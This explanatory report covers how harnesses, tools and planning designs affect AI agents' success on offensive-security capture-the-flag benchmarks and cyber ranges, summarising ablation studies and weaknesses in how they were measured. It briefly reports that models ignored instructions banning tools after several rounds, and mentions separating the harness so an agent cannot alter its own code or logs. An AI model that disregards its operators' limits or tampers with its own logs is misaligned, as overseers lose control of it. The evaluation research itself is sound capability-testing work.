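# How tools and harnesses shape what AI cyber agents can do

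## What a harness does and which tools it gives an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot start a program, open a file or connect to another computer by itself. An AI agent that attacks or defends computer systems is therefore a model combined with a harness (many papers say scaffold), which is software that gives the model a list of actions, carries out the ones the model selects and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude developer Anthropic, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A model that solves a third of a set of hacking puzzles in one harness might solve more or fewer of them in another.

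Security work depends on the harness more than tasks like answering questions do. Much of the research concerns penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which describes a small harness for penetration-testing experiments, lists what makes this work hard to automate. The agent sees only part of the network, its actions have side effects (an exploit can crash the target, and repeated password guesses can lock an account), and the specialist programs are unpredictable and complicated to use.

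### The loop

The simplest useful harness offers one tool, a shell, which is the program that reads typed commands and runs them. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the manual for a shell tool that works with the Claude models, lays out the cycle:

1. The model returns a structured message containing the command it wants.
2. The harness runs that command on a machine under its control.
3. The harness gathers whatever the command printed, error messages included, and sends the text back to the model.
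4. The model asks for another command, which starts the cycle again, or writes an ordinary reply.

The model receives no output while a command is running; the harness returns it all at once. The requests between model and harness don't include the shell's state, so the harness has to start the shell, keep it running and replace it when it breaks.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, divides the same cycle into three functions called Act, Execute and Update. In Act, the model reads its memory and produces a response that contains an action. Execute applies the action, which changes the environment and yields an observation. Update adds the response and the observation to the memory for the next step. The model runs only in Act, while the harness handles Execute and Update and stores the memory.

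The harness determines when a run ends, whether because the agent succeeds, gives up or exhausts its budget. In Cybench, the agent succeeds if it submits the right answer or if the hidden string appears in the output of one of its commands. Giving up can be hard to recognise because models sometimes announce that they are about to use a tool and then fail to use it, according to *ReAct Agent*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect. Some harnesses end the run when this happens. Inspect's standard agent has a "submit" action for finishing, and if the model stops without using it, the harness sends a message urging it to continue. Zhang and colleagues set a budget of 15 rounds per puzzle when they gave the agent no hints. Other harnesses limit messages, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), minutes or money.

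### Tools, environment and rules

When a study reports that its agent had Python or lacked the web, this may refer to the tools named to the model or to the programs and libraries on the machine where the commands run. Both are separate from the rules for memory, attempts and stopping. Experiments that change one of these often change another by accident.

The harness describes each tool to the model in text, which takes up room in every request. Anthropic says its shell tool adds 325 tokens on Claude Opus 5. The wording can matter even when the tool itself stays the same. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes an option for Inspect's shell tool that adds advice about running long jobs in the background without changing how commands execute.

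The execution environment is the machine or container (an isolated, disposable system) in which the commands run, with its programs, libraries and network connections. In Cybench it is a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with penetration-testing programs already installed. A shell is a single entry on the tool list, but it gives the agent access to all of those programs. Taking Python off the list while leaving the Python interpreter in the container therefore does little more than remove a convenience, because the agent can write a script to a file and run it from the shell. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 15 penetration-testing frameworks, found that agents denied specialised tools turned to general ones such as Python, with limited success on hard tasks. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of listing Python when the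 container lacks the library that the task needs.

A harness's rules are its least visible part, including those for how much of the conversation the model sees. The agent in Cybench saw only its original instructions and its last three rounds. A password it found in round two was gone by round six unless it had copied the password into its running notes. Most current harnesses keep far more, so they can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the conversation in the company's coding agent grows with each tool call, and that hundreds of calls may fill the window. By default, Inspect's agent stops when the window is full. Users can instead have the harness drop roughly 30 percent of the conversation or condense the history as the run goes on.

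Long individual outputs also need to be shortened. Anthropic's sample code keeps only the first 100 lines, so the model misses a clue on line 140 unless it looks at the rest of the output. UK AISI also describes harnesses that add a step in which the model criticises its own work, or a filter that inspects each command before it runs. A description such as "we gave the model a shell" omits all of these details.

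### What each kind of access allows

The most limited shell is a one-shot shell, which runs each command in a new process and closes it afterwards. Inspect's basic shell tool works this way. Files that a command creates stay on the disk, but the working directory and any variables are lost. An agent can still do many tasks this way, such as searching files, compiling code or running a scanner. It can also leave a detached process running in the background and check its log with later commands. Without a shell, an agent has only the actions that the harness's developers built in.

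A persistent session is a terminal that stays open between the agent's actions, so that interactive programs keep running. Documentation also uses "persistent" for a weaker kind of session, in which some tasks are impossible. For example, Anthropic's shell tool keeps one process alive, so the working directory and variables survive from command to command, but it cannot handle a password prompt, a full-screen text editor or any other program that waits for typed input.

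The harness in the sample code detects that a command has finished by sending a second instruction, which prints a unique marker line, and reading output until the marker appears. A program that is waiting for input never finishes, so the marker never appears and the session hangs. The harness therefore needs a deadline, after which it kills the shell and everything the shell started, then opens a new one. The new shell doesn't keep the old one's working directory or variables.

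Inspect has a separate session tool without this restriction. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, the reference page for the framework's tools, the model can use it to send any text to the shell, such as a command or the reply to a password prompt. The tool waits up to 30 seconds by default and returns whatever has appeared on the screen. The model may have to call it again to collect the rest.

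Without such a session, an agent has trouble with remote logins, debuggers and Python's interactive prompt. It also has trouble with network services that send a series of questions and require the answers on the same connection, a common format in security puzzles. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) gave its agent, CTFAgent, a dedicated tool for these services. The agent opens a network connection with one action and sends data over it with later ones. The connection stays open until it breaks or the agent closes it.

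In a continuous terminal session, an agent can make a mistake that is impossible in a one-shot shell: typing a command without submitting it. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a continuous terminal in which every command had to end with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one attempt, the model left out the newline, received a notice that no output had arrived for 30 seconds, and concluded that the terminal was faulty. It took eight more of its 15 rounds to send a newline, and then left it out again.

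Python gives the agent loops, arithmetic on very large numbers, exact control over bytes and many libraries. Shell commands can do some of this awkwardly, but a puzzle that requires breaking a cipher, or exchanging hundreds of messages with a server in a precise format, is nearly impossible without some programming language. Which files the Python code can read depends on where it runs. Inspect's ordinary Python tool runs code in the test container. Its "code execution" tool can instead use a service on the model provider's servers, where each run starts fresh and keeps no files. Code running there can do calculations but cannot read the files in the container.

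An agent can read and edit files through any shell, so a dedicated editor mostly reduces effort and mistakes by letting the agent change one line without rewriting the whole file. Removing read access altogether is a much bigger change, because the agent must then infer a program's flaw from how the running program responds instead of looking for it in the source code.

Downloading copies a file from the target to the machine where the agent has its analysis programs. If the agent can only display a remote file, the contents come back as text in the conversation. That works for a short configuration file, but not for a compiled program or a large disk image, which the agent has to pass intact to other software.

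Harnesses give agents different levels of network access. An agent with no connection can attempt only puzzles that consist entirely of local files. Laboratory tests usually connect the agent to the target and nothing else. Some Cybench tasks require this connection as well as local files. In one, the agent receives a copy of the server's code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag is on a server that the agent can reach only over the network. The agent studies the copy and must then get the real flag from the server.

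The model usually runs in a remote data centre, so the harness needs an internet connection even when the target network has none. Happe and Cito solve this by putting the harness on its own machine, which connects to the model's provider over the internet and sends commands to a separate Kali Linux machine inside the test network. The test network can then stay offline. This separation also prevents the agent from accidentally or deliberately altering its own code or logs.

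Open internet access lets the agent install software the experimenters forgot to include, read manuals and look up published flaws. The agent may also find a published solution to the puzzle it is working on, or reach systems that are not part of the test. Inspect can use a search service built into the model provider's systems, so an agent may receive search results even if its container has no network connection. A paper that reports an offline container therefore hasn't established that the agent worked from memory.

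### A login, worked through

Suppose an agent's operators give it a username and password for one of their laboratory machines and ask it to log in and report what the file notes.txt contains. The usual way to log in is SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for encrypted connections to remote computers.

With a one-shot shell, the agent requests the ordinary SSH login command. SSH prompts for confirmation that this unfamiliar machine can be trusted, and then for the password. Nobody is there to type, so the command hangs until the deadline, when the harness kills it. In a harness that follows Anthropic's sample code, the model then receives a one-line message that the command did not finish within 30 seconds. The text of the prompt is lost, so the model has to guess what went wrong, and it has used up one of its allotted rounds.

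With a persistent session that accepts input, the same command returns the question as output. The agent answers it, sends the password in its next action, and then requests the file's contents. This takes perhaps four simple rounds.

The remaining route is a library, a package of ready-made code that a program can call. Paramiko is a Python library that implements version 2 of the SSH protocol, for both the side that connects and the side that accepts connections. Paramiko's *Client* page shows a typical program, which loads the list of known machines, connects, runs a command, and receives the output as data. The password is a value in the program, so no prompt appears. The agent writes a few lines of Python, the harness runs them, and the contents of notes.txt come back in a single round, even from a one-shot shell. Paramiko also has a function that opens an interactive shell and another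 that opens a file-transfer channel, which can download files. The programmer must still supply the password or private key and check that the remote machine is the expected one. For everyday jobs such as running remote commands, Paramiko's maintainers recommend Fabric, a simpler library built on top of it.

All of this works only if paramiko, which does not come with Python, is installed in the execution environment. If the library is missing and the container has no internet connection, the program fails on its first line, and someone reading the log may blame the model.

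Even without a library, the operators could have avoided the prompt by placing a private key on the agent's machine and marking the target as known. A one-shot shell could then have fetched the file with one command. Zhang and colleagues likewise noted that an agent can sometimes manage with smarter commands, chained together so that nothing waits for input. So a missing tool rarely makes a task strictly impossible. It removes the easy methods, but a model that can use the harder ones may still succeed. This is why the measured effect of removing a tool varies so much with the model and the task.

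### How studies express their results

Most experiments use one of two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took their puzzles from competitions, where the first human team to solve each one needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous topics. Flags make scoring easy, but each puzzle usually tests only one skill.

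A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where researchers test multi-step attacks or defences. Happe and Cito used the Game of Active Directory, five Windows servers set up like a badly maintained company network, with Microsoft's Active Directory managing the accounts. It has no single flag to capture, so they counted the accounts the agent took over. Peng and colleagues distinguish three other kinds of benchmark, which test attacking a single machine from start to finish, exploiting publicly catalogued flaws, or carrying out one phase of an attack.

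An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Peng and colleagues, for instance, ran the same framework with its full set of tools and with a reduced set. Ablations are the best evidence about harnesses, provided the component is really gone and the environment has no substitute for it.

The success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that meet the study's stated criterion, and the choice between the two changes the number. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of their puzzles with one attempt each, and 17.5 percent with the same harness design when they counted the best of three attempts. Both figures are out of date as measures of what models can do (Happe and Cito report that two much newer models each took over an entire simulated network in three runs out of five), but the gap shows that the counting rule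 alone can change the result.

Pass@k makes the number of attempts explicit. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding on each attempt, its pass@k for k = 5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore look very capable if it gets five tries and somebody can tell which one worked. Anthropic compares pass@k with the probability that all k attempts succeed, p^k, which is about 0.002 for the same agent. Pass@k matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but p^k matters more to someone who relies on an agent to repair software every night, because they need it to work each time.

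Real attempts are not fully independent. Each would need a fresh conversation and a fully restored target, and some harnesses provide neither. Inspect can let an agent continue after a wrong answer with the failed work still in its memory, which may help it rule out a bad idea or keep it fixed on that idea. Earlier attempts can also change the target, making the next one harder if they locked an account or easier if they left a way in. Happe and Cito point out that discarding an agent's memory does not undo what its commands did to the target.

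Even with perfect resets, applying the pass@k formula to an average success rate causes a separate error, because the formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 0.3, for which the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.83. Its actual average pass@5 is about 0.49, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it cannot do. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken.

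Cost per solved task is total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an agent attempts 40 tasks at $3 each and solves 12, the total is $120 and the cost per solved task is $10. This figure should be reported with the success rate, because an agent that solves only the easiest tasks can have a low cost per solved task. Ranges need a different unit, such as cost per account taken over. Happe and Cito found that this averaged $0.11 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $0.74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, over five runs each. Opus took over accounts more than twice as fast, at about 38 an hour compared with 16 for Gemini, though both rates varied widely between runs.

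## Experiments that add or remove tools

Removing one tool from an agent usually lowers its success rate only slightly if the machine it works on has another way to do the same job. Removing every means of running code lowers it far more, at least on puzzles that require calculation. Most experiments fall between these extremes, and their results depend on the model, the time limit and how the experimenters removed the tools.

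### Withdrawing the shell or Python

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran to learn how to test agents properly. The UK AI Security Institute led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australian and EU colleagues. They used two open-source models, which the report calls Model E and Model F because the aim was not to rank models.

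The agents attempted the 40 professional-level puzzles of Cybench and the 79 easier ones of InterCode-CTF, which come from picoCTF, an educational competition platform. Each agent tried every puzzle ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The harness offered a tool for single shell commands, a shell session and a tool for running Python. The testers then changed one setting at a time, removing the Python tool in one variation and both shell tools in another. The shell and Python stayed installed in the container, and the prompt still listed the missing tool as available.

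Success fell modestly when the testers removed a tool. Model E's success fell most without the shell, while Model F did about equally well whichever tool was missing. When the testers fitted a statistical model to all the variations together, they found no significant effect from removing either tool. The choice of benchmark affected success far more. In one set of runs with all its tools and the standard prompt, Model E averaged 67.5 percent on InterCode-CTF and 10.5 percent on Cybench.

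The agents found substitutes for the missing tools. They started Python from the shell when they had no Python tool, and ran shell commands through Python's built-in modules when they had no shell. Model F also used the harness's text editor nearly twice as often, and Model E used it seven times as often. The agents sometimes kept calling the removed tool, probably because the prompt still mentioned it.

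These detours greatly increased token use. On InterCode-CTF, removing Python added 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F, which Seah and colleagues report as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. Over 790 attempts (79 puzzles, ten times each), that averages about 765,000 and 471,000 extra tokens per attempt. Success rates alone would not have shown most of the effect of removing Python.

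The multiples are hard to reconcile with other results from the exercise. If 372 million extra tokens amount to a 120-fold rise, Model F used only about 3 million tokens in all 790 ordinary attempts, or roughly 4,000 each. Yet about 4 percent of its InterCode-CTF attempts reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and two such attempts would exceed the implied total. The counts may cover different kinds of token or different sets of runs. Token use probably rose a great deal, but the figure of 120 is too unreliable for planning a budget.

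The experiment also doesn't show how an agent would manage without Python, because Python was still there. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests uninstall Python completely or block it from running shell commands. Because the prompt was misleading, some of the lost success and extra tokens may come from calls to a tool that the agent wrongly believed it had. A third variation with a corrected prompt would have separated this effect from that of removing the tools. The testers removed the one-shot shell together with the shell session, so the experiment doesn't measure what a session adds.

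Ten attempts per puzzle left wide margins of error, so "no significant effect" here means that the testers could not tell the effect from chance, and it could still be large enough to matter. Both models also made mistakes when using tools. Model F called a nonexistent tool at least once in 33 percent of its attempts, compared with 2 percent for Model E. Removing a tool might hurt a more reliable model less, because it would recover faster, or more, because it had been using the tool better.

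### A file the agents could not download

A missing network connection can be harder to work around than a missing tool. In one InterCode-CTF puzzle, the agent tried to download a file from the internet. The test container could not look up the numerical address that matched the server's name, so the agent never reached the server. The testers then opened the same address in an ordinary web browser and found the file there.

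Each agent failed this puzzle in all ten attempts. The task was broken in the way Anthropic warns about, but in a table of results those 20 failures look like a lack of skill. More attempts would not have changed the score while the fault remained. Another way of running Python would not have helped either, because programs in the same container generally depend on the same lookup. The testers could have fixed the problem without allowing internet access by copying the file into the container beforehand.

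Another puzzle had a smaller fault. Its instructions mentioned a file called encrypt.txt, but the file in the container was encrypt.py. An agent could still solve the puzzle by listing the folder and finding the right file. Even so, Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to the wrong name.

To estimate how common such faults were, the testers searched the InterCode-CTF transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found at least one such phrase in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. This measure is rough, because a timeout can come from the agent's own slow program, and a fault in a failed attempt didn't necessarily cause the failure. Seah and colleagues think the affected puzzles were still solvable by other means and that more capable models would probably have solved them, but they accept that the faults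 may have lowered the scores.

A language model also read the transcripts for signs of trouble. In about half of the runs, it found that the agent had tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. It flagged failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard puzzles (those that agents solved less than half the time) and in very few easy ones. It flagged missing programs about as often, usually in the same puzzles.

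The lack of internet access may have made these puzzles hard, or the agents may have tried to install programs or search for help because they were already stuck. Rerunning the hard puzzles with a working connection would show whether the lack of access made them hard.

### Prompts, budgets and repeated attempts

Besides tools, the exercise tested two longer prompts, one asking the model to reason in steps and the other adding a worked example. On InterCode-CTF, Model E's average fell from 67.5 percent to 62.0 percent with the first prompt and 62.8 percent with the second. Model F's fell from 56.5 percent to 55.6 and 50.8 percent. The changes on Cybench were smaller. The prompts had no significant effect in the statistical model, so the safest reading is that the extra instructions didn't help.

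Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, even though Model E had reached the original limit in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts. In 28.9 percent of its attempts, Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. Model F did so in 12.4 percent of its attempts, and it tended to give up long before reaching the token limit.

The testers also used finished attempts to estimate the effect of smaller token budgets, counting a success only if the agent had achieved it within the budget. On both benchmarks, the gains from larger budgets flattened out before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of a large budget, so this threshold applies only to these two models.

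Repeated attempts were important for interpreting the other results. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode-CTF puzzles, Model F solved 45 at least once and also failed them at least once. The same was true of Model E on 39 puzzles. With only one attempt per puzzle, around half of the results could have gone either way, and researchers could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a tool. The uncertainty in the average success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

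One setting did have a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, lowered Model E's success. On InterCode-CTF, going from 0.55 to 1.15 led Model E to make 142 percent more distinct tool requests, while its score fell by 39 percent. Model F changed little, possibly because its other settings limited the randomness. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show the drop for Model E.)

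### From no code to any library

Unlike the joint exercise, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, included tests in which agents had no way to run code. Three models attempted 15 cryptography puzzles at three levels of access. At the lowest level, the agent could read the files but could not run anything. At the middle level, it could run Python with only the modules that come with the language. At the highest level, it could also use the internet, command-line programs and any library it managed to install. Each model tried every puzzle three times at each level, for 405 runs, with limits of five minutes and 25 rounds per run.

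| Model | No code | Python standard library | Any library or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 3 of 45 (6.7%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 22 of 45 (48.9%) | 24 of 45 (53.3%) |
| All three | 7 of 135 (5.2%) | 58 of 135 (43.0%) | 53 of 135 (39.3%) |

Running code helped most on puzzles with the most demanding arithmetic. RSA, a widely used encryption method, works with enormous whole numbers, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. None of the models solved an RSA puzzle by reasoning alone, but with Python they succeeded in 57 percent of RSA runs. Running code helped less on puzzles that depend on spotting patterns. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, solved a simple Greek cipher every time without it. No model solved any of the three puzzles on stream ciphers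 and hashes, whatever tools it had.

Iordache deliberately chose puzzles in which tools seemed likely to help, so the overall gain of 38 percentage points is specific to this kind of task. Iordache also enforced the access levels through instructions to the models, and had to repeat the ban on tools in every round after noticing that the models tended to ignore such requests after the first five to ten rounds.

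Success fell slightly when models went from the standard library to unrestricted access, which is harder to explain. Iordache proposes that unrestricted access helps only models above a threshold of reasoning ability, because weaker models waste effort choosing and installing software, while stronger ones use it as a shortcut. But the evidence for this is thin. Out of 45 runs, Claude 4.5 Haiku had seven fewer successes and Grok 4.1 Reasoning had two more, which could easily be luck.

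The five-minute limit may also have contributed to the loss, since it includes installation time. On puzzles that agents solved at both levels, successful runs took 82.7 seconds on average with unrestricted access, against 68.8 seconds with the standard library. Iordache attributes the difference to failed installations. However, Claude 4.5 Haiku ran out of time less often with unrestricted access (20 runs, down from 27), so slow installations cannot explain all of the loss. Two of its runs crashed, and another 12 failed without crashing or reaching the time limit. None had ended that way with the standard library. Repeating the test with the useful libraries already installed would show how much of the loss came from managing software and how much from having too many options.

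Results on one puzzle, BabyRSA-2019, changed strongly in the opposite direction. Agents solved it in one of nine runs with the standard library and in eight of nine with unrestricted access. Iordache found that, with unrestricted access, agents had settled on a ready-made function in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, to find the next prime number after a given one. With only the standard library, they had to write their own. Without this puzzle, the overall drop is much larger, from 57 successes in 126 runs with the standard library to 45 with unrestricted access.

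Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a single library. None isolates paramiko, the SSH library from the login example. The agents gained internet access and every other package at the same time as sympy, so sympy's role is inferred from what they did in successful runs. The result does support the limited conclusion that a library can turn a puzzle agents nearly always fail into one they nearly always solve, if it does exactly what the puzzle needs and the agents struggle to write a replacement in time. It doesn't show how much an agent would gain from paramiko.

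A proper test would use two containers that differ only in whether the paramiko library is installed, and would stop the agent from installing it. Many test environments allow installation. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, agents can add programs and Python libraries during a run. Leaving paramiko out there would mostly measure the effect of having to run one installation command. The researchers would also have to run the test with both kinds of shell, because an interactive session can make the library unnecessary.

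### More programs, and knowing how to call them

Researchers can also install security software in the container before the agent starts. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 puzzles of NYU CTF Bench, a collection from the CSAW student hacking competition. It extended an existing harness called D-CIPHER, in which a planner assigns individual jobs to executors. In a factorial experiment, which varies several settings in combination to separate their effects, a Kali Linux container with over 100 penetration-testing tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points over an Ubuntu container.

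Across 200 puzzles, a gain of that size would mean 19 more solved. The paper's abstract doesn't list the models or puzzles in the factorial part, so the figure may not be an average over all ten models. It also doesn't show whether the gain came from a few essential programs or from the whole collection. An agent needs different software to attack a compiled program than to attack a website.

The comparison also depends on what was installed in the Ubuntu container. The original starter container for *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) ran Ubuntu but came with radare2, a program for taking apart compiled code, the mathematics package SageMath, and netcat, which opens network connections. If Merves and colleagues started from something similar, they compared a modest toolkit with a large one. The attacking container in *AgentCyberRange* also runs Ubuntu, yet it includes network scanners, exploitation frameworks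 and password-testing tools much like those in Kali, so the name of the operating system is a poor guide to the tools installed. Readers can't interpret such a comparison unless the study publishes its list of installed programs.

Merves and colleagues found that extra prompting was less useful than extra software. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category of puzzle often lowered success when the environment was already well equipped. In the joint exercise, longer prompts also did not help two much weaker agents.

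An installed program is useful only if the model can write a correct command for it. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill separately with 5,000 plain-English requests covering 1,642 Kali tools. The model had to turn each request into a single command. It received the request alone, the request with 20 possible program names, or the request with those names and the programs' official documentation.

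Given only the request, the open-weight models chose the right program 72 percent of the time on average, but wrote exactly the right command only 22 percent of the time. With the list of program names, they chose the right program 95 percent of the time and wrote the exact command 28 percent of the time. Documentation then raised exact commands to 73 percent. So the models mostly know, or can work out from a short list, which program to use, but they have much more trouble with its options. They invent options, or write a singular where the program expects a plural.

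Without hints, stronger commercial models did better but still made many mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 61.7 percent of the commands exactly right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 44.0 percent. Most of the gap comes from requests that Claude Opus 5 didn't answer, rather than from weaker knowledge of the tools. It answered 3,675 of the 5,000 requests and scored 59.9 percent on those, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suspect that the provider's safety restrictions blocked many of the others. Tests that give an agent a full set of security tools may therefore measure whether the model will use them as well as whether it can.

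KaliBench probably understates how well these models would do as agents. It allows one try and never runs the command, whereas an agent sees the error message and can open the program's help page in the next round. It also marks a command wrong if it achieves the same result with a different program. Even so, the jump from 28 to 73 percent suggests that agents should look up unfamiliar programs before using them. This is compatible with the poor results for tips in the Kali study, because general advice about web puzzles doesn't include the exact spelling of a particular option, and an agent in a container with many tools installed can usually find the manual by itself.

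### Terminals, web search and the mouse

The earliest comparisons of access methods date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues ran their two best-performing models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four versions of the Cybench harness. In the standard version, the model wrote notes and a shell command in each round. The "action-only" version dropped the notes, which changed how the model worked but not its tools. The other two versions changed the tools. One replaced the one-shot shell with a continuous terminal, where GPT-4o repeatedly failed to press Enter, and the other added web search.

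GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 puzzles with one attempt at each, so a difference of one or two puzzles between harnesses could easily be luck. The joint exercise later used ten attempts per puzzle and showed how often the same agent solves a puzzle on one attempt and fails it on another.

In 2024, Abramovich and colleagues introduced EnIGMA, which had two tools for working with interactive programs. One was a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the agent can inspect its memory. The other kept a connection to a remote server open between actions. According to *CTFExplorer* (2026), a benchmark of web puzzles, these tools improved success on challenges that require interaction with a terminal.

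EnIGMA's overall score doesn't show how much the debugger and server connection improved its results. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists EnIGMA at 13.5 percent on NYU CTF Bench and the original D-CIPHER at 19.0 percent, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of work among three agents. But the two complete systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, let alone the effect of the debugger or the server connection.

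An average over a whole benchmark also hides the value of specialised tools. If 15 percent of puzzles need an open connection, and a tool that provides one raises success on those puzzles by 20 percentage points, the overall score rises by only three points. An ablation of a debugger is therefore most informative when it reports separate results for the puzzles that involve running a compiled program.

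Scores on NYU CTF Bench have since risen far higher. Running in Merves and colleagues' extended version of D-CIPHER, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 59 percent of the puzzles, 40 percentage points more than the original system. That is over four times the gain they measured from Kali Linux. The harness and the models both changed between the two results, so their effects can't be separated precisely, but newer models probably account for most of the improvement.

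*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a Kali Linux computer with a graphical desktop, which they saw through screenshots and controlled by clicking and typing. The 36 web puzzles came from NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and InterCode-CTF. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four of them, or 11.1 percent. GPT-5 solved three. Claude 4 Sonnet solved none, although it scored 43.9 percent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, compared with 27.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

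Ren and colleagues also varied what the agents could see. Some received only the screenshot, while others also got a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, or numbered marks over parts of the image. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded from this and from the agents' mistakes that planning and tool use limited performance more than perception did. Agents often ran several scanners and then ignored the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the most tools, about 5.3 per run with plain screenshots, and solved one puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 2.3 per run.

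The conclusion about perception is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show what an agent loses by working with a mouse instead of a shell, because all three versions used the same desktop controls. The most popular program, dirb, which searches a website for hidden pages, runs from the command line, so the agents were presumably opening a terminal window and typing into it. To measure the loss from using a graphical interface, researchers would have to give the same models the same puzzles through an ordinary shell tool.

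The small numbers are another reason for caution. Ren and colleagues list Claude 4 Opus as solving two puzzles in one set of results and none in another, both with screenshots alone. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do on a desktop. The researchers' observation about the software may stay relevant for longer. They note that many security programs require an expert to set a large number of parameters by hand, and they suggest redesigning such programs, or building new ones, for agents.

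## Experiments that change planning, prompts and memory

When an agent's tools stay the same, changing how it plans and remembers its work improves its performance only a little on short puzzles. The improvement seems larger on long attacks, where the agent must remember what it found dozens of steps earlier, but the clearest evidence for this comes from researchers testing a system they built themselves.

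### The main designs

The simplest design, often called ReAct (from "reason" and "act"), is just the loop of commands and results. The model keeps no separate plan, so everything it has learned is somewhere in its conversation.

A plan-first agent writes out its steps before taking them. One version, ReWOO, plans all its tool calls in advance, so the model doesn't have to reprocess a growing conversation after every call. This works if the steps are predictable, but in cryptography the result of one calculation often determines what to calculate next. Another version, ADaPT, splits a task into smaller ones only when it judges the task too complex or a direct attempt fails.

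In tree search, the agent proposes several approaches, scores them, follows the most promising and goes back to another if that one fails. Planner-and-executor designs such as D-CIPHER divide the work among several model instances, and some systems give them specialised roles, such as exploring a website or criticising the plan. This keeps each instance's conversation short, but each instance gets only the information that the others pass on.

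### Five designs on the same puzzles

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared five agent designs on 74 cryptography puzzles. Every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had a shell, the mathematics package SageMath and a tool for submitting flags. Each had one attempt per puzzle, limited to 30 minutes and 30 rounds. All the puzzles were static, meaning the agents could solve them from local files without contacting a server.

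ReAct solved 26 puzzles (35.1 percent), ADaPT solved 25, and ReWOO and LATS, a tree-search design, solved 23 each. The baseline, which wrote and ran a single solution, solved 22 (29.7 percent). The 5.4 percent gain that Voet reports is ReAct's lead over this baseline in percentage points, or four puzzles.

The baseline also had tools. Like the other designs, it first explored the puzzle's files in a loop, but it could then run only one program, with no chance to correct it. The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of a second try at the code. Of the 33 programming errors that Voet counted in the baseline's runs, 21 were mistakes such as calling a function that doesn't exist, which an agent in a loop can fix after reading the error message. Voet concluded that the other designs helped get code working but did not produce new cryptographic ideas.

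A difference of four puzzles is small when each puzzle was attempted only once. In the joint exercise, the same agent could solve about half of the InterCode-CTF puzzles on one attempt and fail them on another. The results by type of puzzle rest on even fewer cases. ReAct did best on RSA, solving two thirds of those puzzles, while the single-pass baseline did best on classical ciphers.

The more elaborate designs used more tokens or time. ADaPT used 93 percent more tokens than the baseline on successful runs and 132 percent more across all runs. LATS took about 2.3 times as long as the baseline to solve a puzzle and ran out of time on 18.9 percent of puzzles, compared with 6.8 percent for ReAct. Voet had limited LATS to three candidate plans to keep its resource use comparable, so a larger search with more time might do better. ReAct did at least as well as the more elaborate designs and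 often used less than half as many tokens as ADaPT on the same puzzle, though the thesis gives no average for how many more tokens ReAct used than the baseline.

### Dividing the work among several agents

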